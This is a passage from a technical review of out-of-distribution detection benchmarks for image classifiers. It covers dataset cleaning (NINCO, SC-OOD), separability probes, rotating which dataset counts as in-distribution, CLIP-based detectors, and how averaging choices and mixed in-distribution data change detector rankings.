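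To fix this, they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes absent from ImageNet-1K and inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions displayed to remind them of the 1,000 ID classes. They discarded an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they were in doubt. This left 5,879 images.

On clean images, a detector's remaining mistakes are informative. The best combination of classifier and detector on NINCO accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Fur seals are hard to tell from sea lions, but a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, recognised 92% of them.

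Cleaning a dataset image by image is slow, and the result is clean only for the ID classes the inspectors checked for, so a benchmark with a different ID dataset needs a new inspection. Bitterwolf and colleagues also chose the 64 classes by judgement, since nobody can draw a random sample from everything a detector might encounter. A mean over these classes therefore doesn't predict the error rate in a particular application.

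Good results on photographs also don't guarantee good results on simpler images. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of synthetic images as "unit tests". A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. With one common network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white and grey image.

### Separating sources instead of content

Cleaning does not remove differences in how two datasets were made, and a detector can use these differences to score highly without recognising new content. This may have happened on Textures, where SCALE reached an AUROC of 97.5% in tests by Long and colleagues, ten points above the ideal detector in the table. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 20% of images in a version of Textures without four overlapping classes, and even on that version the ideal detector would reach only 90%. SCALE must therefore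 label as OOD many images that contain ID objects. It may miss the objects because they are hard to recognise in a close-up, or it may respond to the look of texture photographs, and either would raise its AUROC.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addressed the problem directly. In the usual benchmark with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, a perfect detector had to accept dogs from CIFAR-10 and flag dogs from Tiny ImageNet. They built a new benchmark, SC-OOD, which assigns images to ID or OOD by what they show. They first matched the classes, so that six dog breeds in Tiny ImageNet counted as dogs, and then searched the remaining classes for individual images with ID objects. The images they found moved to the ID side:

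| Dataset | Images | Moved to ID for CIFAR-10 | Moved to ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

They moved no images from Textures, SVHN or the other CIFAR dataset. OpenOOD later removed such images instead of moving them.

Scores fell sharply on SC-OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, ODIN's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8% and its FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0%. Results were similar for the energy detector, which combines all the raw outputs into one score, and for MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree on OOD images.

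But moving images by meaning caused only a small part of this. SC-OOD also used a different set of Tiny ImageNet images and a different way of shrinking them, and an appendix gives the FPR95 after each change:

| Tiny ImageNet images | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images, coarse resizing | 0.46% | 1.56% | 0.01% |
| Validation images, coarse resizing | 14.3% | 22.8% | 59.1% |
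| Validation images, smooth resizing | 49.9% | 45.6% | 61.5% |
| The same, with ID images moved | 55.0% | 50.6% | 68.6% |

The last change added between 5 and 7 points, about a tenth of the total rise for each detector. Most of ODIN's rise came from the change in resizing method. The coarse method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies single pixels and leaves the picture grainy, while the smooth one, bilinear interpolation, averages neighbouring pixels. Most of MCD's rise came from replacing the test images with validation images from the same dataset. Neither change introduces a new kind of object, so the near-perfect scores must have depended heavily on something other than content. The total fall in these scores is therefore good evidence that detectors separated the sources, but a poor measure of how much the overlapping classes mattered.

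Reassigning images by meaning also leaves a covariate shift on the ID side. Yang and colleagues' standard classifier was right on 95.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images and on 92.54% when the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images were included, which implies an accuracy of about 72% on the added images. The difference between dogs from the two datasets therefore seems to matter, although Yang and colleagues regard it as negligible. As in the full-spectrum test, flagging some of these images as OOD would prevent wrong answers, even though it counts as a mistake.

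### Near-OOD datasets from the same source

Another way to make source differences less useful to a detector is to take ID and OOD images from the same source. Each near-OOD group in OpenOOD v1.5 includes a dataset chosen for this reason. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a source, and SSB-hard comes from the same larger collection as ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues also excluded older resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Ahmed and Courville had gone further in 2020 and argued for holding classes out of a single dataset.

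Taking OOD images from the same source as ImageNet-1K brings back the problem of ID objects in those images. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked five test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K and found ID objects in at least 20% of the images in each. One reason is that ImageNet-21K's classes overlap. Its police dog class, for example, mostly shows German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

NINCO, by contrast, contains no known ID objects, but 37 of its 64 classes come from iNaturalist and most of the rest come from other outside collections, so differences between sources remain. The suite therefore lacks a near-OOD dataset that is both free of known ID objects and from the same source as the ID images. Good results on both SSB-hard and NINCO are more convincing than good results on either alone, because the two datasets have different faults.

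### Checking separability with a probe

Long and colleagues proposed a test of the benchmark itself, the OOD Separability Probe (OSP). It measures how well the features of a trained classifier could separate a given pair of ID and OOD datasets if someone provided labelled examples of both:

1. Take a classifier trained on the ID dataset and freeze its features, the numbers it computes just before its last layer.
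2. Take half of the OOD dataset and an equal number of ID images.
3. Train a linear classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart from these features.
4. Compute the probe's AUROC on ID and OOD images.

The check takes about ten minutes on one graphics card. Long and colleagues ran it on the five OOD datasets of the ImageNet-1K suite and on the three covariate-shifted datasets from the full-spectrum variant. The middle column gives the best AUROC among ten ordinary detectors, which had no such training on the OOD dataset.

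| Dataset compared with ImageNet-1K | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| NINCO | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| SSB-hard | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-R (other styles) | 88.5% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 58.9% | 66.5% |

When the probe and the detectors both score very high on a dataset, as they do on iNaturalist and Textures, the dataset is no longer useful for comparing good detectors. Long and colleagues keep such datasets as basic checks. A low probe score means the classifier's features may contain too little information for any detector to succeed.

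The probe cannot show why two datasets are separable. It trains on images from both, so it can use any difference between them, including resizing, camera or style. ImageNet-C has the same 1,000 classes as the ID data, yet the probe still reaches 98.7% on it. A high score is therefore not evidence that an OOD dataset contains new content. Long and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet-1K may make the features sensitive to unintended factors.

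On SSB-hard, the best detector scores almost 20 points below the probe, which Long and colleagues take as a sign that detectors have much room to improve. But by the earlier calculation, an ideal detector that accepts the ID objects in SSB-hard would reach only 79.2%, two points above the best detector. Much of the gap could therefore come from differences that a detector of new content should ignore. Testing on a cleaned version of SSB-hard would help settle this. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide cleaned samples from eleven older test sets, though each sample had only 400 images before cleaning.

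## Giving each dataset a turn as in-distribution

One detector's results can be arranged in a table where each row is an ID dataset, each column is an OOD dataset, and each cell holds the detector's AUROC or FPR95 on that pair. A benchmark with one fixed ID dataset fills a single row. Using each dataset in turn as the ID dataset fills every cell except the diagonal, which stays empty because a dataset cannot be OOD relative to itself.

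Each row shows which OOD datasets are hard to detect for a given ID dataset, and each column shows whether an OOD dataset is hard to detect in general or only for some ID datasets.

### Why the table is not symmetric

Swapping the ID and OOD datasets can change the result, as it did for CIFAR-10 and CelebA in the 12-pair results. A better-known example comes from generative models that compute a likelihood, the probability density they assign to an image. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself, so treating low-likelihood images as OOD fails for this pair.

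*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) restates the result in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Lower means more likely. The averages were 3.46 for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so the average for SVHN was about 3,287 bits per image lower than for CIFAR-10.

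They repeated the experiment with a diffusion model and with Glow, a model that maps images to random noise through reversible steps. The training dataset had little effect on how the datasets ranked by likelihood, and SVHN tends to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two the model was trained on. A likelihood detector therefore works when SVHN is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD, but fails when they are swapped. Earlier studies they cite link high likelihood to simple images, with the highest values for images of a single colour.

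If a score doesn't depend on the ID dataset at all, the AUROCs in the two directions add up to 1, because swapping the roles turns every correctly ordered pair of images into a wrongly ordered one. An AUROC of 0.95 in one direction then means 0.05 in the other. Real scores do depend on the ID dataset, so the two AUROCs rarely add up to 1, but a tendency to rate simple images as more in-distribution, whichever dataset is ID, still makes them differ.

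### Five Glow models against each other

Dauncey and colleagues also filled a complete table. They trained Glow models on SVHN, CelebA, GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 (ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels), and tested each model against the other four datasets. Their detector uses the gradient of the likelihood, which measures how strongly an image would change the model's parameters if training continued on it:

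1. Compute the image's log-likelihood and its gradient for each layer of the network.
2. Take the logarithm of each gradient's squared length.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each of these numbers on held-out ID images.
4. Score a new image by its negative log density under these distributions, so that unusual gradients give a high OOD score.

The idea is that training has already adapted the parameters to ID images, so the gradients for those images should be small. The table gives the AUROCs for single images and the row averages calculated from them.

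| ID dataset | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD | GTSRB as OOD | CIFAR-10 as OOD | ImageNet32 as OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | – | 0.982 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| CelebA | 0.988 | – | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| GTSRB | 0.986 | 0.926 | – | 0.913 | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.875 | 0.516 | 0.755 | – | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.801 | 0.300 | 0.997 | 0.438 | – | 0.634 |

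The largest difference between the two directions is for CelebA and ImageNet32. The detector separates the two almost perfectly when CelebA is ID, but when ImageNet32 is ID, it scores most faces as more ordinary than the ID images, and the AUROC is 0.300, well below chance. The two rows with varied photographs have the lowest averages.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the task itself. ImageNet contains dogs, ships and trucks, so a detector with ImageNet32 as ID should accept many CIFAR-10 images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the detector should flag most ImageNet32 images because they show something outside the ten classes. Dauncey and colleagues doubt that the pair is a fair test for a detector without class labels, because they see no meaningful boundary between the two datasets.

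The number of images per decision also matters. When the detector scored batches of five images from the same dataset, the average rose from 0.721 to 0.965 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.634 to 0.880 for ImageNet32. The higher figures don't apply when images have to be judged one at a time.

### Rankings that change from pair to pair

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, gave early evidence that no detector is best in every row, so one row is not enough to choose a detector. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID in turn and tested each against the other two and against CelebA, STL-10, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. They excluded pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16 of the 18 pairs. Every classifier had the same architecture, and no detector used OOD images for tuning.

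They counted the pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another, first with all the ID training images and then with a tenth of them:

| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the softmax baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats the softmax baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |

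No detector won on every pair, and the ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis reversed with less training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to Mahalanobis needing many images to estimate its covariance matrix. Tuning both detectors' constants on OOD images did not remove the reversal. Mahalanobis then won on 11 of 16 pairs with all the training images and on 6 with a tenth of them.

They built two toy datasets of points in a plane to show why neither kind of detector is always better. In the first, the OOD points lie far from the ID points and far from the boundary between the two ID classes. A linear classifier is most confident far from its boundary, so the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point reaches 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points beside them. The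 classifier has low confidence on the OOD points, so the softmax baseline reaches 100%, but the distance detector reaches only 32.5% because the stray points are so close to the OOD points.

The toy datasets show that the order can depend on the data. The results for real images are less specific because the 16 pairs vary both the ID and the OOD dataset, so the win counts don't show which one caused a reversal.

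### Seventeen in-distribution datasets

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested many more ID datasets. Changing the ID dataset required no training because they used CLIP, a vision-language model that has already learned to match images with text. CLIP turns an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity, so they could make a classifier for a new ID dataset just by writing a phrase for each class.

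They compared seven detectors on 17 ID datasets:

- MaxLogit uses the image's highest similarity to any class name.
- MCM applies the softmax function to the similarities and uses the largest result.
- MSP is the same but with CLIP's own, much sharper scaling of the similarities.
- GL-MCM adds a similar score for small patches of the image.
- Energy uses the similarities in place of a classifier's raw outputs.
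- Mahalanobis estimates its class averages from unlabelled ID images.
- NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of other words from WordNet, an English dictionary database, and treats a match with one of them as a sign of OOD.

Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. The table shows five of the 17 rows for four of the detectors. Each value is an average over several OOD datasets, and lower is better.

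| ID dataset | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |

NegLabel is the best of the seven detectors on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Someone who chose a detector from the ImageNet-1K row alone would therefore pick the worst one for handwritten digits. Mahalanobis accepts almost no OOD images when the ID dataset is satellite images, but almost all of them when it is ImageNet-1K.

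The audit also shows that the asymmetry between two datasets can occur with a single network. MCM on CLIP accepted 35.6% of CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 was ID, and 88.7% of CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 was ID. Only the class names and the roles of the images changed between the tests. A list of 100 names probably offers more chances of a close match, such as "pickup truck" for a CIFAR-10 truck.

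### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals by two properties of the similarities ℓ_c between an image and the name of each class c. Level is the largest similarity, max ℓ_c, and measures how well the image matches its best class name. Sharpness is the largest similarity minus the average, max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c, and measures how far that match stands out from the rest.

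For example, one image may have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class names, and another 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15. Their levels are 0.30 and 0.25, but both have a sharpness of about 0.067. MaxLogit rates the first image as more ID-like. MCM gives them the same score, because adding the same amount γ to every similarity multiplies the numerator and denominator of its softmax by exp(γ/T), where T is the temperature, and this factor cancels.

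When T is large compared with the spread of the similarities, the MCM score for K classes is approximately

1/K + (max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c) / (K × T),

so it orders images almost entirely by sharpness. In their tests, replacing MCM with plain sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points. Energy behaves differently. It is approximately log K plus the average similarity plus half the variance of the similarities, so it mostly follows the overall level.

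This explains several rows of the table. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 class names, and an ID photograph usually matches one of them much better than the rest, which favours MCM. Satellite images don't match any of their class names sharply, so sharpness hardly helps MCM separate them from OOD images. For bird photographs, the level alone separates ID from OOD nearly perfectly, but MCM discards it.

NegLabel depends on the coverage of its additional words. Its selection procedure chose nearly the same words for other ID datasets as for ImageNet, with an overlap of 89.5% to 93.0%. With these words, NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST.

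De la Jara and colleagues tested the explanation by giving detectors the information they lacked. They expressed a detector's own score, the level and the sharpness as percentiles among ID images, and took the lowest of the three as the new score, so that one unusual value is enough to flag an image. For this test they also included level and sharpness measured on patches of the image. On five OpenOOD suites, the average FPR95 of MCM changed as follows:

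| What they added to MCM | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6% |
| Sharpness | 37.5% |
| Level | 32.0% |
| Level and sharpness | 30.5% |
| Entropy of the softmax output | 47.2% |
| Random noise | 54.1% |

Level helps most, as expected if MCM discards it, and the noise result shows that another reason to flag images doesn't help by itself. These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method was developed on smaller samples from the same five suites. On two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, the method again lowered MCM's average FPR95 but made 5 of the 10 individual results worse.

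### Separating a change of ID from a change of OOD

When a benchmark changes its ID dataset, it often has to change its OOD datasets too, and either change could alter the ranking. De la Jara and colleagues therefore used two arms. In the native arm, they paired each ID dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or MNIST, with the OOD datasets from its own OpenOOD suite. In the shared arm, they paired ID datasets such as CUB-200, Food-101 and EuroSAT with the same OOD images from the ImageNet suite.

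The shared arm gives the clearest evidence that the ID dataset alone can reverse a ranking. Against OOD images from the same pool, MCM beats MaxLogit by 14 points with ImageNet-1K as ID and loses to it by 21 points with CUB-200 as ID. In the native arm, a difference between the CIFAR-10 and MNIST rows could come from the ID dataset or the OOD images, but each row uses OOD images that were selected for its ID dataset.

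When several ID datasets share the same OOD images, some of those images can belong to ID classes. NINCO, for instance, includes doughnuts, which are also a class in Food-101. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove these overlaps, because no complete list matches the shared images to the classes of every ID dataset. They therefore call these rows stress tests rather than strict tests of new content. Overlap can't explain the reversal on CUB-200, though, because MaxLogit accepted only 2% of the OOD images there as ID.

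Changing the ID dataset also changes the number of classes. De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of the ImageNet classes against fixed OOD data and found that MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Some of the difference in results between ImageNet-1K and a ten-class dataset may therefore come from the number of classes rather than the images.

They then repeated the audit with CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using 18 ID datasets and the five detectors that need neither additional words nor a fit to ID images. They averaged the six styles of the DomainNet collection into one result, which left 13 results per detector. The best detector changed with the network on 7 of the 13. On ImageNet-1K, for example, GL-MCM was best with CLIP and PE-Core, and MCM was best with SigLIP2.

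On each of the other six datasets, the same detector was best with all three networks. It was MaxLogit on CIFAR-100, MNIST, CUB-200, Food-101 and Oxford Pets, and Energy on EuroSAT. The ranking for a given ID dataset is therefore often stable across networks, and there is stronger evidence against applying it to another ID dataset than to another network.

### From a row to one number

Each row contains several results, and how a benchmark summarises them can decide which detector ranks first. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) lists the image counts for the five OOD datasets in the ImageNet-1K suite, with one fewer NINCO image than the original 5,879. The last three columns show how much weight each dataset gets under three common summaries.

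| OOD dataset | Images | All images pooled | Plain mean of datasets | Near and far averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 49,000 | 55.6% | 20% | 25% |
| NINCO (near) | 5,878 | 6.7% | 20% | 25% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 10,000 | 11.3% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Textures (far) | 5,640 | 6.4% | 20% | 16.7% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 17,632 | 20.0% | 20% | 16.7% |

Pooling gives SSB-hard more weight than the other four together, which can reverse a comparison. With ImageNet-1K as ID, De la Jara and colleagues ran MCM on SigLIP2 and on PE-Core. SigLIP2 had the lower FPR95 on SSB-hard, at 79.2% against 85.3%, while PE-Core was better on Textures, at 42.7% against 54.1%. Applying the three sets of weights to their five results gives these totals:

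| Summary | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| Plain mean of datasets | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Near and far averaged first | 55.5% | 55.6% |

SigLIP2 leads PE-Core by 2.3 points when the images are pooled, PE-Core leads by 1.0 point in the plain mean, and the two are practically equal when each group counts for half. All three averages come from the same results, so a paper that reports only an average has to state how the average was calculated.

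The choice of average also matters for CIFAR-100, which has two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets in the suite. A plain mean gives the near-OOD group a third of the weight, while averaging within each group first gives it half. Lee and Kang found that this choice changed their CIFAR-100 results by more than one AUROC point, which is enough to reorder detectors with similar scores.

### Mean, worst case and rank

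A full table also needs a second summary, across its rows. The table below covers 16 of the audit's 17 ID datasets. De la Jara and colleagues left out DTD because their OOD pool contained images from it. The means and worst cases are theirs, and the ranks are calculated from their rounded results. Rank 1 is the best of the seven detectors, and tied detectors share the average rank.

| Detector | Mean FPR95 | Worst FPR95 | ID dataset with the worst result | Mean rank |
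|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 96% | ImageNet-1K | 2.4 |
| NegLabel | 36.5% | 89% | CIFAR-100 | 2.7 |
| MaxLogit | 51.3% | 100% | Infograph | 4.1 |
| GL-MCM | 52.4% | 96% | Quickdraw | 3.3 |
| MCM | 55.8% | 98% | EuroSAT | 4.4 |
| MSP | 63.7% | 98% | EuroSAT | 5.3 |
| Energy | 68.1% | 100% | Clipart and Infograph | 5.8 |

Mahalanobis has the best mean and the best mean rank, and NegLabel has the best worst case. The mean is a useful basis for choosing a detector for many kinds of ID data when some failures are tolerable. The worst case matters more to someone who can't check the detector on each new ID dataset, but even NegLabel isn't a safe choice for them, because it accepts 89% of OOD images in its worst case.

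Ranks are less sensitive to extreme results, but they don't reflect the size of a difference. MaxLogit has a slightly better mean than GL-MCM but a clearly worse mean rank. It does much better on some datasets, such as CUB-200, where the FPR95 is 2% against 47%, but a large lead improves its rank no more than a narrow one. Ranks also depend on which other detectors are compared, so adding an eighth could change the order of the first seven.

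The worst case depends on a single row. Without CIFAR-100, the worst result for NegLabel would be 70%, on MNIST. Adding ID datasets can worsen the worst case but never improve it, so worst cases from benchmarks with different lists of datasets are not comparable. Each row is also an average over OOD datasets, so individual cells can be worse. With ImageNet-1K as ID, MCM accepts 61% of OOD images on average, but 88.7% of those from SSB-hard. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the result for the worst ID dataset along with the mean, and retesting a detector whenever the ID dataset or the network changes.

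### Cells that share a model

The 20 cells are not independent experiments, because all the cells in a row share one trained model and one set of ID test images, and for FPR95 they also share a threshold. An unusually good or bad training run therefore shifts the whole row. In the table of Glow models, the choice of ID dataset accounts for about 52% of the variance among the 20 AUROCs.

Treating the cells as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Dauncey and colleagues compared their gradient detector with the typicality test, which flags an image if its likelihood is much lower or much higher than the average for ID images. On single images with Glow models, the gradient detector had the higher AUROC in 17 of the 20 cells. If the cells were independent and the two detectors equally good, 17 or more wins would happen by luck about once in 780 tries.

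When each row is instead treated as one result, the gradient detector has the higher average for four of the five ID datasets, and the typicality test is marginally ahead for SVHN. If the two detectors were equally good, the gradient detector would still win four or more of the five rows by chance 19% of the time (6 of 32 cases). The gradient detector may well be better, since some of its wins are large, but five models are too few to establish this by counting wins.

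Related datasets cause the same problem between rows. Five of the 16 rows in the audit's averages use drawings, paintings and other renderings from DomainNet. If these five count as one dataset, the mean FPR95 falls to 29.0% for Mahalanobis and 33.8% for NegLabel, and the gap between them grows from 1.6 to 4.8 points. All 16 rows also use the same CLIP network, so we can't tell from them how much the results depend on that network.

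A benchmark builder can deal with this by training several models per ID dataset with different random seeds and calculating uncertainty from whole rows. Adding OOD datasets makes each row more precise, but it doesn't make up for having few ID datasets.

### What a very large pool adds

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* introduces *Gbench*, a collection of 200 OOD datasets that allows each ID dataset to be tested against many more OOD datasets. It includes medical images, surface cracks, butterflies, faces and satellite images, as well as the usual benchmark datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ODIN's AUROC ranged from about 57% to 100% across 150 of the 200. A benchmark with five OOD datasets could therefore give almost any AUROC in that range, depending on which five its builder picked.

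The difficulty of an OOD dataset also depends on the ID dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the hardest OOD datasets showed faces, monkeys and drones, which may resemble its cats, dogs and airplanes. With Clothing1M as ID, the hardest tended to have white backgrounds, as many clothing photographs do. A dataset of leaves was hard for Clothing1M but easy for CIFAR-10. Datasets with simple colours and patterns, such as those of cracks and numbers, were easy for both.

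The average FPR95 varied even more between ID datasets, although the classifiers were about equally accurate:

| ID dataset | Classification accuracy | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | 71.3% | 29.7% |
| Faces | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 86.6% |
| Medical images | 70.8% | 95.6% |

Some of the 66-point range may come from differences in the OOD datasets, because the researchers removed different ones for each ID dataset to avoid overlapping classes. But those removals are unlikely to explain the whole range. The medical dataset also has only two classes, which the researchers suspect gave the network little reason to learn useful features.

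A long row of OOD datasets also lets researchers predict results on new data. The researchers measured, without labels, how clearly a detector's scores fall into two groups on a mixed set of images. They used 150 OOD datasets to learn how this measure relates to FPR95 and tested the relation on the other 50. For the softmax baseline, the predictions were typically off by about 3.5 points. Five OOD datasets would have been too few to fit and test such a relation.

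Gbench doesn't replace a rotation, because it provides 200 OOD datasets but was used with only a handful of ID datasets. It can show how well a detector for CIFAR-10 performs on many kinds of OOD image, but it gives little evidence about whether the best detector for CIFAR-10 is also the best for other ID datasets.

### Benefit and cost

A rotation is most useful for a general claim, such as that one detector is better than another. The audit gives good reason to distrust such a claim when it is based on a single row. The other rows matter much less to someone who will only ever use one ID dataset, and the computing time may be better used for more OOD datasets and repeated training runs with that ID dataset.

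Adding a row takes little compute with a fixed network such as CLIP, but ordinary classifiers need at least one more training run for each row. Each row also needs its own check for ID objects among the OOD images.

Testing a few contrasting ID datasets can reveal much of what a full rotation would. In the audit, CIFAR-100 and the DomainNet paintings would have been enough to show that each of the seven detectors can exceed an FPR95 of 80%. Those two datasets are easy to choose only in hindsight, but the result suggests starting with ID datasets that differ in content, style and number of classes before adding similar ones.

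## Several datasets together as in-distribution

A benchmark with several ID datasets tests whether one detector can accept different kinds of images without accepting images that fall between them. For example, if CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA are ID, the detector has to accept frogs, house numbers and faces but flag DTD's textures and CIFAR-100's apples. In *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, Singh, Luo and Li (2021) give the practical example of a roadside bin that accepts glass, cans and plastic for recycling and treats everything else as garbage.

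Few benchmarks combine several datasets as in-distribution (ID). Yang and colleagues note that builders usually choose one. Most of the evidence on mixed ID data comes from anomaly detection research, which usually combines classes from one dataset, so the ID and out-of-distribution images come from the same source.

### An example with two centres

Suppose a network reduces every image to one number, and within each dataset that number is normally distributed with variance 1. Two ID datasets of equal size have means of −3 and +3, and an OOD dataset has a mean of 0.

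The overall mean of the ID data is 0, which is also the mean of the OOD images, so a detector that measures distance from this mean gets almost every comparison wrong. For an ID image X from the dataset at +3 and an OOD image Z, the detector ranks the pair correctly if |Z| > |X|, which happens exactly when Z − X and Z + X have the same sign. These two numbers are independent and normal, with means −3 and +3 and variance 2, so Z − X can be positive and Z + X can be negative, each with probability 0.017. The AUROC is therefore 2 × 0.017 × 0.983 = 0.03, and by symmetry it is the same for the dataset at −3.

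Measuring the distance to the nearest ID centre repairs most of the damage:

| ID data | OOD score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dataset at −3 | Distance from its centre | 0.97 | 15% |
| Both datasets | Distance from the overall mean | 0.03 | 100% |
| Both datasets | Distance from the nearest ID centre | 0.93 | 30% |

Even the better detector does worse with two ID datasets than with one. To accept 95% of ID images, it has to accept every image within 1.96 of a centre. With one ID dataset, most of the OOD images it accepts are below −1.04. With two, it also accepts OOD images above +1.04, so FPR95 doubles.

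The benchmark reveals the faulty detector only because the OOD data lie between the ID datasets. If the OOD data were centred at +9, both detectors would have an AUROC of almost 1. A single four-versus-one split can easily miss the fault because it has only one OOD dataset. A three-versus-two split has two OOD datasets, either of which could reveal it.

Some real detectors summarise the ID data in a similar way. The main detector of Rouzoumka and colleagues uses feature averages. If the ID data combined two unlike datasets, many of these averages could fall between them. Their tests with single ID datasets don't show how much this would matter.

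### More ID classes, same comparisons

*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) measured what happens when the ID side grows from one class to all classes but one. Its detector, DN2, takes features from a network already trained on ImageNet and scores an image by its average squared distance to the nearest ID training images. It uses no ID class labels. The paper compared DN2 with Geometric, which learns to identify the rotation or shift applied to an ID image and flags images on which it does this badly.

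| Detector and dataset | AUROC with one ID class | AUROC with all classes but one as ID |
|---|---|---|
| DN2, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 71.7% |
| Geometric, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| DN2, CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 71.0% |
| Geometric, CIFAR-100 | 78.7% | 57.3% |

The 20.8 points that DN2 loses on CIFAR-10 must come from the eight extra ID classes in its reference set, not from harder pairs of classes. Both columns average over ten choices of class and contain the same 90 ordered pairs of an ID class and an OOD class. The pairs have equal weight because every class has 1,000 test images.

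The loss is easy to understand with DN2's method, because adding reference images can only bring an image's nearest neighbours closer. A cat is far from every airplane, but it has close neighbours once dogs are also ID. The distances for ID images shrink less because those images already had close neighbours of their own class.

Bergman and colleagues explain Geometric differently. The method works only if the network fails on unfamiliar images, but a network trained on varied images can learn to recognise rotations of new classes too.

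When tested with one ID class, a detector with a single centre also looks more reliable than it is. When Bergman and colleagues replaced all of DN2's reference images with their average, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.5% to 91.9%.

Singh and colleagues tested intermediate ratios on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing. DeepSVDD trains a network to map ID images into a small sphere, and DROCC trains one to distinguish ID images from artificial variations of them. DeepMAD, their own detector, uses the ID class labels. The table gives the mean AUROC over different choices of ID classes.

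| Detector | 2 ID, 8 OOD | 5 ID, 5 OOD | 9 ID, 1 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCC | 0.816 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.652 |
| DeepMAD | 0.833 | 0.774 | 0.761 |

If each mean covers every possible choice of classes, all three columns again give equal weight to the same 90 pairs. The steady fall then measures the effect of enlarging the ID group, which is smallest for the detector with labels.

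### Five CIFAR-10 classes against the other five

Some detectors learn to reconstruct the features of ID images and use the reconstruction error as the OOD score. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) explains why mixed ID data are a problem for these detectors. A layer that computes y = xw + b and is trained to make y equal x can do so by setting w to the identity matrix and b to 0. It then copies OOD inputs too, so their error is also small. The more varied the ID images are, the easier this shortcut is compared with learning what they have in common.

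Their detector, UniAD, makes copying harder in three ways:

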